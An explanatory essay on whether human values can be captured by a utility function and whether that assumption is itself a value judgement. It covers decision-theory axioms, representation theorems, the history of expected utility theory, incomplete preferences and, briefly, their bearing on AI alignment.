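# Can Human Values Be Represented by a Utility Function, and Is Assuming So a Value Judgement?

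## What it means to represent values by a utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a real number, so that one option is at least as preferred as another exactly when its number is at least as high. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and judge policies. Decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would choose when the outcome is uncertain, and many AI researchers treat them as the form in which a machine could learn what people want. Expressing a person's wants as numbers is attractive because it turns "do what is best for this person" into "make this number as large as possible", a problem that mathematicians and engineers know how to approach.

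Representing a person's values by a utility function assumes that what they care about is ordered enough to be captured by a single number for each option. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether human values are that orderly. Some critics add that the assumption is itself a judgement about how people ought to value things. Both disputes depend on a few definitions, and several of the terms involved, especially "utility", have misleading everyday meanings.

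### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

An option is anything a person could compare with something else, such as a job, a holiday, a medical treatment or a gamble with known odds. A preference is a comparison between two options from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from judgements that something is good, which concern only one thing, and from impersonal judgements that one thing is better than another.

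Decision theorists usually begin with weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B when they rate A at least as highly as B. If they weakly prefer A to B but not B to A, they prefer A outright. If they weakly prefer each to the other, they are indifferent. If they weakly prefer neither to the other, they have what Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call a preferential gap. Their example is someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but the person has no exact rate at which to trade pay against fulfilment and no overall preference between the two careers.

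To an observer, this looks a lot like indifference, since the person might shrug in both cases. The small-improvement test distinguishes them by adding one dollar to the lawyer's salary. Someone who rated the two careers exactly equal should now prefer law, because a dollar more is better than a dollar less. If the person still has no preference, they did not rate the careers exactly equal.

One person can be indifferent between two options while another has a gap between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may regard the bundles as equally good while another finds no way to rank them, so the difference in kind between apples and oranges doesn't determine whether a person has a gap. Some gaps exist only because the person hasn't thought about the choice yet, and these close after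 a little reflection. Others could close in several different ways, or will not close at all.

The different meanings of "prefer" add a further complication. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for one over the other, and an all-things-considered judgement in favour of one. A diner can choose the salad, like the steak most, and judge the fish the wisest choice.

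### Putting numbers on a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through an example with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any rule that gives Cardiff the highest number and Amsterdam the lowest is a utility function for this traveller. Here are three such rules, labelled u, v and w:

| Destination | u | v | w |
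|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Only the order of the numbers matters in an ordinal utility function, so u, v and w are interchangeable as ordinal functions. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness works the same way. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but that doesn't mean topaz is eight times as hard.

In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the differences in utility also matter. On both v and w, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, so v and w represent the same values. On u the two differences are equal, so u represents different values. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature. Multiplying v by 4 and adding 1 gives w, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

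Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to measure the distances between utilities. Suppose we offer the traveller a lottery ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The method assumes that the traveller ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. On v, the ticket's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

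When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice can depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

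Even a cardinal function doesn't show how satisfied a person is in absolute terms, or how their satisfaction compares with someone else's. Two travellers might have the same preferences over these destinations, and over lotteries between them, while one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### Four conditions

Some patterns of preference fit no utility function. One example is a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns each option a real number, and of any two real numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, so it cannot represent two options as unranked. Four conditions matter most in what follows.

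Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone comparing two phone contracts will probably meet this condition, but it is less clear that they could rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Whether they can depends heavily on what "prefer" means. If it just means choosing, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who has to pick will pick something. But a person may have no judgement about which option is better, so completeness can fail if "prefer" means making that judgement.

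Transitivity requires that anyone who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. To satisfy this condition, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice. A car buyer could violate it by comparing the first and second cars on speed, the second and third on safety, and the third and first on looks. The buyer might then prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

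Continuity is the condition that no option is infinitely better than another, so a small enough risk can always be traded against a gain. More exactly, if a person ranks A below B and B below C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to them as B. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death in return for ten dollars, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

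Independence is the condition that a component shared by two gambles does not affect which one you prefer. For example, a friend will toss a coin to decide whether you spend Saturday helping her move house. If you don't have to help, you can go to the coast or to a museum. If you prefer the coast to the museum, independence requires you to plan for the coast before the toss, since the chance of having to help is the same either way.

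Completeness and transitivity alone guarantee an ordinal utility function over a finite list of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, published in 1944, shows that all four conditions together guarantee a cardinal utility function over gambles.

### What "utility" does not mean

For Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, utility was pleasure or happiness. Economists once similarly explained a choice by how much pleasure the chooser expected from it. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. Economists had derived preferences from utility, but they came to treat preferences as basic and utility numbers as a record of them.

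In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome complains that economists continued to use "utility" for a person's good as well, and that many moral philosophers have picked up the habit. On the technical definition, a person's preferences maximise utility automatically, because "has greater utility" just means "is preferred". This does not imply that the preferred option is good for them. Preferences also need not be selfish, so a parent who would die to save a child can have a utility function.

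Broome also shows that a cardinal utility function need not measure how good something is for a person. Suppose a day goes well for someone in exact proportion to the hours they spend on philosophy. If utility measured that good, a guaranteed hour would have the same expected utility as a coin toss between two hours and none. But a cautious person may well prefer the guaranteed hour. A utility function can represent this preference by assigning, say, 0 to no hours, 0.7 to one and 1 to two, which gives the guaranteed hour an expected utility of 0.7 and the coin toss 0.5. These utilities represent how the person ranks gambles, but they are not proportional to how well the day goes.

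Representing values by a utility function does not presuppose utilitarianism, the moral view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. An egoist can have a utility function, and so can someone who thinks utilitarianism is deeply wrong.

### Preferences and values

Here, a value is something like honesty, health, beauty or friendship. Values are reasons for preferences, which rank one option above another. For example, the would-be lawyer's concern for financial security is a value, and it could lead them to prefer law to poetry.

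Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preference as a "thin" concept, because it conveys only that one thing ranks above another. Honesty and health are "thick" concepts. Applying them requires knowing a good deal about what honest people do or how a healthy body works, and they combine description with approval. A record of somebody's preferences may therefore not show why they hold them. For example, two patients may both refuse an operation, one from fear of pain and the other because she wants to be at her daughter's wedding that day. If a surgeon offered a painless operation on the same date, the first would accept and the second would still refuse.

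*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws the contrast a little differently, treating values as what people really care about and preferences as dependent on how people currently understand their options. On either account, a person's preferences can change while their values stay the same, for instance when they learn that a favourite charity wastes its money.

Values can also be expressed as partial preferences, which rank options from one point of view. Someone choosing a design for a new building might rank the candidates separately by cost, beauty and fire safety. Philosophers often treat such partial rankings as the person's different reasons. The overall ranking, if there is one, has to come from combining them, and a utility function over whole buildings represents only that overall ranking.

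Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, often use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and judged that 79 per cent never define values and 82 per cent use preferences as a proxy for them.

### Choices, present values and idealised values

The statement "this person has a utility function" can mean at least three things: that a utility function describes the person's choices, their present values, or their idealised values. People frequently confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

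The claim about choices is the most modest. It holds if some assignment of numbers fits what the person picks across the situations in question. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind, though economists have mostly not gone that far. The claim about choices goes naturally with the as-if reading, on which a utility function only summarises choices and doesn't describe anything in the person's head. A smoker who reliably chooses cigarettes over chocolate, and either over an apple, fits a utility function over these three goods even if she wishes every day that she could stop smoking.

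Her wish is why the claim about present values is kept separate. That claim is about what she cares about now, including things she fails to act on, and it holds only if all these concerns together rank her options as a utility function requires. Her choices are an imperfect guide to what she cares about. A research post from Google DeepMind (2020) notes that people may choose irrationally or on false information, and that people living with poverty or discrimination sometimes lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. Someone who never applies for a better job may therefore still value one highly.

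Idealised values are what a person would value after more information, time and reflection. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives several cases where these differ from what the person values now. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was a simple robot with no feelings. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap holiday tickets accordingly. On reflection, she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last.

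Francene's preferences are not transitive, so no utility function describes her choices, though one might still describe her idealised values. A utility function does fit the smoker's purchases, but we may learn little from it about what he values, now or on reflection.

The claims can also be descriptive, about how things are, or normative, about how they ought to be. One person like Francene is enough to refute the descriptive claim that people's holiday preferences never run in circles. She isn't a counterexample to the normative claim that they ought never to, since she may be making a mistake. Expected utility theory is used to make both kinds of claim, that people choose the option with the highest expected utility and that they should. It predicts many real choices badly, which counts against it as a description but doesn't settle whether people should follow it.

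Claims about a person's choices or present values are descriptive. The claim about idealised values is harder to classify because it resembles a prediction about what someone would come to value but depends on first deciding which changes count as improvements. The candidates Carlsmith lists include coherence and consistency. Anyone who counts these as improvements has already required some of the order that a utility function needs. Critics suspect that at points like this, an apparent choice of model rests on a value judgement.

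## The argument that the assumption is a value judgement

Put as an argument, the critics' suspicion has four premises:

1. A utility function does not simply describe what people do, because some of what they do fits no such function.
2. The data do not force anyone to use a utility function, because other models fit the same behaviour.
3. Anyone who uses one anyway has to count some of a person's responses as errors.
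4. Deciding which responses are errors is deciding how the person ought to value things.

If all four are true, anyone who represents a person's values with a utility function has judged how that person ought to value things, even if they thought they were only choosing a model.

Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, describe a study that closely fits this pattern. In 2001 Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to rank medical treatments. Some guaranteed a certain number of extra years of life, while others offered a chance of extra years and a risk of immediate death. The researchers doubted that expected utility theory described such answers well, so they first fitted cumulative prospect theory, a model that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman designed to match how people actually respond to risk. From the fitted model they derived an expected utility model of each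 participant, which they took to show how the participant should have ranked the treatments. Beck and Jahn complain that the researchers say little to justify using the expected utility model as the standard.

The first two premises are factual. Experiments provide evidence on whether behaviour fits a utility function, and the answer may vary with the kind of choice. A result about inference supports the claim that the data leave the choice of model open. It shows that any behaviour fits any goals if we can assume whatever we like about how well the person pursues them.

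The premise about errors is ambiguous. In statistics, an error is the gap between a prediction and an observation, but the word can also mean a person's mistake. If a model predicts that a shopper will buy tea and she buys coffee, the prediction was wrong, but she made no mistake. An economist can therefore use a utility function that mispredicts one choice in ten without judging how anybody ought to value things. The argument succeeds only against a modeller who treats the mismatch as the person's mistake, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did. That is most likely when someone uses the function to advise people or decide on their behalf, so the conclusion is true of only some uses of utility functions.

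### Three meanings of "normative"

Critics often express the conclusion by calling the utility function "normative", and they could mean at least three things by it.

They could mean that it states a rule of rationality, which applies to everyone who reasons, whatever they care about. "Don't believe contradictions" is a plausible example. If transitivity is such a rule, then Francene, whose holiday preferences are circular, is irrational no matter who is modelling her.

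They could instead mean that it contains a modeller's decision to treat a response as a mistake and overrule it. That decision may rest on a rule of rationality, but it may also rest on habit or mathematical convenience.

Or they could mean that using the function affects whose concerns, or which concerns, get weight. This can happen without any ruling, and without anyone intending it. Suppose a careers service requires the person torn between law and poetry to choose, and she picks law because she has to pick something. A utility function fitted to her answer will treat the extra pay as worth at least as much as the lost fulfilment, though she never made that comparison. A service that relies on the function will then steer her towards well-paid work.

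Weights also matter when a function covers several people. Roff's *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses reinforcement learning, in which engineers train an AI system to maximise a numerical reward. She points out that giving extra weight to friends, family or fellow citizens produces a very different result from counting everybody equally. She also argues that reinforcement learning amounts to a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. That seems too strong, since a designer could reward a system for serving one selfish person. But somebody has to choose the reward, and that choice also sets how much weight each person gets.

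The four premises imply that the modeller has made a ruling. They don't show whether a rule of rationality supports it, so a defender can accept the conclusion and answer that the ruling is correct. Inspecting the formula doesn't settle the matter either. *Norms and Descriptions* looks for a feature that would make a theory of expected utility normative or descriptive in itself and finds no obvious one, and people can use the same theory either way.

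### Friedman and Savage's indirect evidence

Economists have not always kept the two uses apart. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage offered expected utility theory as a hypothesis about behaviour. They showed that one person could sensibly buy both insurance and lottery tickets if the curve relating wealth to utility bent one way over some ranges of wealth and the other way over others. They claimed that people behave as if they consulted such a curve, not that they actually do, and that accurate prediction was the only test of this claim.

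Direct evidence was scarce, however, and in a second paper in 1952 Friedman and Savage looked for indirect evidence. According to Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they restated the theory as a set of axioms, essentially completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and argued that these were very appealing on reflection. They expected a reader who considered one of the axioms to agree that it "is not one he would deliberately violate". They wrote that this was "some reason for supposing that people do actually tend to avoid flagrant violation".

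Starmer objects that Friedman and Savage's argument is missing a premise. They argue that because people accept an axiom as a principle they would not deliberately violate, they probably behave in accordance with it. But approving of a principle is different from following it, so Friedman and Savage also need to assume that people rarely act against principles they believe they would not deliberately violate. This is hardly obvious, since many people who would never deliberately overspend are still overdrawn by the end of the month.

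A theory of the mind in which principles govern choices would supply the missing premise, but Friedman and Savage had said that mental processes were irrelevant. They could instead treat the premise as a fact about behaviour, but the evidence goes against it. Savage himself violated independence when he first saw a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Other experimenters have changed what people choose by rewording the options, although almost nobody thinks the wording should matter.

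Starmer is more sympathetic to the argument that people might learn to respect the axioms in markets, where violating them can lose money. People typically demand much more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and this gap tends to shrink in certain repeated auctions. But he found little direct evidence that markets push people towards expected utility in particular. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had also shown in 2001 that someone can violate most of the usual axioms and still be safe from a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves a person worse off.

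Friedman and Savage also thought the axioms had survived many chances to fail under "casual observation". Starmer doubts that everyday life offers many such chances. The axioms mostly concern consistency between choices, so an observer can see transitivity fail only by watching the same person choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Asking oneself "would I violate this?" is no better a test, because someone who has just accepted a principle will tend to answer in line with it.

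Economists continued to let the appeal of axioms guide their descriptions of behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, published in 1979, implied that improving a gamble's prizes could sometimes make people like it less. Several leading theorists treated this as a fatal flaw. Kahneman and Tversky had tried to avoid it by assuming that people discard options they notice are plainly inferior, but the economist John Quiggin objected that this allowed people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which he called an "undesirable result". Starmer later tested for such cycles and found very strong evidence of them, so the prediction Quiggin disliked was a success if the aim was to describe behaviour.

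In *The Mysterious Methodology of Rational Choice Theory*, Clarke notices a similar habit in work on ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on a coin toss than on whether the Japanese stock market will rise, even if they have no reason to think a rise more or less likely than a fall. Economists who build theories to accommodate this preference think it very important to defend it as rational, which they would not need to do if their theories only described people.

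Starmer isn't sure that such commitments are bad for economics, since researchers may need some assumptions that they don't keep questioning, but he objects to mistaking the commitments for evidence. In *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues* (2005), he concludes that an axiom's appeal is not a convincing reason to pick one descriptive theory over another. His examples show that some prominent economists let their views about how people should choose shape their accounts of how people do choose, but not that everyone who writes down a utility function has done the same.

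### The disputed "normative turn"

Some historians think economists changed their minds about what expected utility theory was for. Hands (2012), in *Normative Rational Choice Theory*, describes a "normative turn", after which most economists no longer regarded rational choice theory as an adequate description of economic behaviour. In the usual telling, early supporters offered expected utility as a description, Allais presented them with his counterexample around the time of a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, and they responded by recasting the theory as an account of how people ought to choose. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, reports that Hands raises the possibility that this was a "defensive methodological move". If it was, it would be strong evidence for the critics, because economists would have kept their formula and reclassified the people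 who didn't fit it as irrational.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) examines the conference proceedings and finds that most supporters of expected utility theory were already defending it as a normative theory rather than a description of behaviour. Jacob Marschak told the meeting that the theory was "too rigid" as a description and that only its normative use was defensible as it stood. Paul Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining real behaviour and defended "its normative interest". Savage presented his axioms as principles of conduct. Only Friedman made a sustained attempt to discuss the theory as an empirical generalisation.

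Allais's counterexample does not appear in the proceedings, and he wrote it up later that summer. He wanted to show that a prudent, rational person could violate expected utility theory. He thought everyone already accepted that the theory misdescribed real people. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, traces the change in Savage's reasons for supporting the theory to letters that he, Samuelson, Friedman and Marschak exchanged in 1950, two years before the conference.

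The proceedings and letters from the time are better evidence than a story decision theorists told each other afterwards, and they count heavily against the idea of a retreat. But they give little support to the claim that expected utility was a neutral choice of model, because they show that several of its most influential supporters valued it as a norm before Allais's counterexample appeared. It has been used as both a description and a norm ever since. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, calls it economists' "predominant descriptive and normative model" of choice under uncertainty, while acknowledging evidence that people may systematically depart from it.

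Even if the theory is treated as a norm, evidence can still bear on it. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that Savage's case for his axioms as norms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

### Whether the theory is normative at all

Economists who call expected utility theory normative usually mean that it tells people how they ought to choose. Małecka argues that none of the reasons they give justifies this claim.

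Some say that the axioms define rational choice. Małecka replies that this leaves open whether anybody ought to be rational in that sense. Others say that the axioms are an ideal. She answers that the theory can then guide only people who want to choose in that way, and that almost any theory of behaviour could be used like this. A theory of altruism, for example, could guide people who want to be altruists. She gives a similar answer to people who cite money pumps. Avoiding a money pump is a benefit, and the theory may help people who want that benefit, but other theories are useful in the same way.

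Małecka spends longest on the philosopher Francesco Guala, who suggested in 2000 that economists have a special way of testing normative theories. They start from an informal idea of rationality, roughly that people should pursue consistent ends by suitable means and never pick a plainly worse gamble. They then revise the formal theory where it conflicts with this idea or requires more than the idea does. Guala used this "normative falsification" to explain why some theorists gave up independence and kept transitivity. Małecka accepts much of his history but not the label. She argues that falsifying a theory means testing it against data, not against a value one already holds. Scientists' values influence much research without turning the resulting theories into norms.

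Her argument works against anyone who goes straight from a definition of rational choice to the claim that people should choose that way. It is less decisive against the theory itself, because she sets aside the debate about whether people ought to be rational. If they ought to be, and if the axioms correctly state what rationality requires, then the theory does imply how people ought to choose. Economists have mostly not argued for either claim. Until someone does, modellers can't justify calling a response a mistake just by citing expected utility theory.

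Małecka adds that treating expected utility theory as a norm distorts research. Behavioural economists try to explain choices that depart from the theory but tend to assume that choices consistent with it need no explanation, even though the same mental process could produce both.

### Frictionless planes and accurate predictions

A defender of utility functions can reply that every model relies on idealisations, such as the frictionless planes in physics. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are idealisations of this sort, which theorists adopt to make their work easier. He compares them to the assumptions that fluids are incompressible and that populations grow at a constant rate. On this view, someone who assumes completeness is not making a judgement about how people should live.

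This is a good reply, but if completeness is only a convenience, then a person with a preferential gap has made no mistake, and the modeller has no right to fill the gap for them. Beck and Jahn conclude that, of the axioms, only transitivity can confidently be said to describe how people ought to be. Independence is disputed, while completeness and continuity usually just simplify the mathematics. Beck and Jahn find it odd to suppose that people have a reason to rank options whose values are incommensurable. They think an idealised model may still offer some guidance by picking out a pattern in judgements we already have good reason to accept and extending it to cases where we are unsure, though on that account the model's authority comes from those judgements.

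Friedman replied that only predictions matter. This is hard to fault for claims about choices. An insurer who wants to know how many customers will buy a policy needs a good forecast, whether or not the customers have utility functions in their heads. But whether an omission spoils a forecast depends on what we are forecasting. The blog post *Idealisations in Economics* repeats Friedman's example that air pressure has little effect on how fast a baseball falls from a low height but a big effect on how fast a feather falls. Ignoring a shopper's indecision between apples and oranges probably does little harm to a forecast of fruit sales. Ignoring indecision matters a lot more when a doctor wants to know how a patient weighs a longer life against a less painful one, because the indecision may be the most important thing to learn.

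Accurate prediction also can't justify using a function to correct people. Bleichrodt and colleagues derived expected utility models because they wanted results that could differ from the participants' answers. Predicting those answers would not have shown whether the corrections were right.

This suggests that an idealisation becomes a norm when a modeller uses it to overrule people's actual responses. A block on a real slope slides more slowly than the frictionless equations predict, and a physicist who cares about the difference adds friction to the equations. When a person's response conflicts with their supposed utility function, the modeller can likewise revise the function or tolerate the inaccuracy, but can also treat the response as a mistake and overrule it. Economists do this when they replace people's actual preferences with purified preferences, the consistent ones that people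 would supposedly have if they reasoned without error. The same function could be a harmless idealisation when used to forecast sales, but a norm when a hospital uses it to overrule a patient's choice.

### What a defence would have to show

Defending the assumption empirically means showing that a utility function does describe people, and describes them better than the alternatives do. Such a defence has to pass three tests.

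The function should predict choices better than equally flexible rivals. Friedman and Savage could explain both insurance and gambling because they let their curve bend wherever necessary, and a flexible enough curve will fit many facts once they are known. A fair comparison gives the competing models similar flexibility and tests them on new choices.

The function should also stay the same however the question is worded. If a patient's answers imply one function when the doctor mentions the chance of survival and another when the doctor mentions the chance of death, the doctor has no obvious way to tell which function represents the patient's values.

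Researchers should let people decline to rank two options, rather than force completeness by making them pick one. They should then use the small-improvement test to tell indifference from a preferential gap.

Success on all three would support the claim that a utility function describes a person's choices, and perhaps their present values. It would not show that people whose responses don't fit the function ought to change those responses. To show that, someone would have to accept that the assumption is a judgement about how to value, and argue philosophically that the judgement is right.

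One such defence would show that every rational person must satisfy the axioms, whatever they care about. It would have to cover completeness, continuity and independence as well as transitivity, and explain why people ought to satisfy them, which a definition of "rational" cannot do.

The other would appeal to endorsement by the people modelled. When Savage realised that his answers to Allais's choices violated independence, he reconsidered, decided that the principle was sound, and reversed one of the answers. A modeller who had corrected that answer for him would have been doing what he wanted. Mongin recommends experiments that record people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and that pay special attention to participants whose judgements show them to be rational. He argues that their endorsement of a rule gives it a kind of support that choices alone do not. But the participants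 must also be free to reject the rule. Allais had thought hard about the same choices, and he defended the answer that Savage reversed.

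## What the representation theorems prove

Defences of utility functions usually start from a representation theorem, which proves that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a function of a certain form. The simplest such theorem takes a few lines to prove, and the proof shows where the utility numbers come from.

### Scoring a finite list

If a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, we can score each option by counting the options to which the person weakly prefers it, including the option itself. For the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, Amsterdam scores 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3.

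These scores always form a utility function. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A scores at least as high as B. If A does not beat B, then by completeness the person prefers B to A. B then beats everything A beats, as well as B itself, which A does not beat, so B scores higher. A therefore scores at least as high as B exactly when the person weakly prefers A to B.

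The scores go wrong if either condition fails. In Francene's circle of holiday preferences, each city is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, as though she were indifferent between them. The person torn between law and poetry might also have a third option, law with an extra dollar of pay. Law and poetry are each at least as good only as themselves, so they score 1, while better-paid law is also better than law and scores 2. The scores therefore rank better-paid law above poetry, although the person doesn't prefer it. No other way of assigning real numbers would work, because any two real numbers can be compared and their order never forms a circle.

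Preferences over a finite list of options can be represented by an ordinal utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive, and the function's numbers add no information beyond the ranking.

### Infinitely many options

Counting how many others each option beats doesn't work when an option can beat infinitely many. A different proof works if we can number the options first, second, third and so on. But completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee a utility function when options vary continuously, as lengths of time do.

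The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954 with a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A patient has this kind of ordering if they rank treatments by how long they would live and consider comfort only when two treatments offer exactly the same length of life. The patient can compare any two treatments, and their preferences never form a cycle, so the preferences are complete and transitive.

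Suppose a utility function represented the patient's preferences. For each length of life, the patient prefers living that long in comfort to living that long in pain, so the function gives these two options different numbers, with an interval between them. The interval for a longer life lies entirely above the interval for a shorter one, so no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each length of life has a fraction of its own. But there are more lengths of life than fractions, because all the fractions can be written in one endless list, and no such list can include every point on a line. So no utility function represents the patient's preferences.

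Economists have sometimes overlooked the problem. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticises Fama and Miller, two finance scholars, for claiming that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function when the options are bundles of goods. The two conditions aren't enough even when there is only one good. Giving each option an infinite list of numbers instead of a single number, and ranking the lists in dictionary order, doesn't always help.

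The patient's preferences are not continuous. For options without gambles, continuity means that a preference between two options still holds after small enough changes to either. The patient prefers ten years in comfort to ten years in pain, but would choose the pain if it came with even an extra thousandth of a second of life. Debreu showed that completeness, transitivity and this form of continuity together guarantee a utility function over bundles of goods.

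Continuity matters much more when choices involve gambles. Without gambles, if doctors measured life in whole days and scored comfort from 0 to 1, the number of days plus half the comfort score would represent the patient's preferences.

### From gambles to distances

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence, then there is a utility function over outcomes such that the person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. Johanna Thoma points out in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that the probabilities can be objective chances or the person's own degrees of belief, provided that we already know them.

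Suppose a tenant ranks a garden flat above a flat over a bakery, and the bakery flat above a basement. We can assign the garden flat a utility of 1 and the basement a utility of 0, then vary the odds of a lottery between these two until the tenant is indifferent between the lottery and the bakery flat. The continuity axiom guarantees that such odds exist. If the lottery then gives a 70 per cent chance of the garden flat, the utility of the bakery flat is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

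So far, 0.7 records only one answer, but independence lets us use it in other choices. Suppose a letting agent offers the tenant a coin toss between the bakery flat and the basement. The tenant rates the bakery flat exactly as highly as the 70 per cent lottery, so by independence we can replace the flat with that lottery without making the coin toss any better or worse. This gives the tenant a 35 per cent chance of the garden flat and a 65 per cent chance of the basement. They should therefore prefer a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the garden flat and a 60 per cent chance of the basement. A tenant who prefers the coin toss violates at least one of the four conditions. The general proof uses the same method to turn every lottery into one between the best and worst outcomes.

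Here continuity can fail with only three outcomes. Suppose someone wants ten dollars but would refuse any chance of death to get it, as many people say they would. If a utility function represented these preferences, staying alive without the money would need a higher utility than the expected utility of any gamble between ten dollars and death. As the chance of death shrinks, that expected utility approaches the utility of being ten dollars richer. Staying alive without the money would therefore need at least as high a utility as being ten dollars richer, but the person prefers to be ten dollars richer. The theorem excludes anyone who gives one value absolute priority over another, as some moral and religious views do.

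We chose the scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't imply that the bakery flat is 70 per cent as good as the garden flat. If we had put the basement at 10 and the garden flat at 20, the bakery flat would have scored 17, which is 85 per cent of 20. As with the traveller's destinations, only the ratios of differences stay the same.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* explains why decision theorists take only these ratios seriously. Stretching or shifting the whole scale never changes how expected utility ranks gambles, but other changes generally do. Squaring the tenant's utilities, for instance, would keep the flats in the same order but lower the bakery flat's utility to 0.49. The tenant would then wrongly appear to prefer a 60 per cent chance of the garden flat to the certainty of the bakery flat.

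### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, the assumption that a person can always say which of two options they prefer. They thought a theory without it was possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they considered this "less satisfactory" and never published the details.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single function that respects whatever preferences a person does have. If they prefer one lottery to another, the preferred lottery gets a higher expected utility, and if they are indifferent, the two lotteries get the same. In a 1964 correction, he reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but holds under a stronger continuity assumption.

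Even when Aumann's function exists, we can't recover the person's preferences from it, because it also ranks options the person leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem with a multi-utility representation, which uses a set of utility functions to describe incomplete preferences. The person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

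For example, suppose someone judges jobs by pay and freedom. The weight they put on pay may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rest goes to freedom. Each weight gives one utility function, and the table shows the two extremes.

| Job | Pay | Freedom | Utility with weight 0.3 on pay | Utility with weight 0.7 on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| A with a rise | 11 | 2 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

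Job A scores higher when the weight on pay is 0.7 and job B scores higher when it is 0.3, so the functions rank the jobs differently and neither job is better. Raising A's pay to 11 makes it better than the original A at every weight, but B still scores higher at 0.3, so the person has no preference between the better-paid A and B. By the small-improvement test, this is a preferential gap. The gap closes once A's pay exceeds about 19.3, because A then scores higher than B at every weight.

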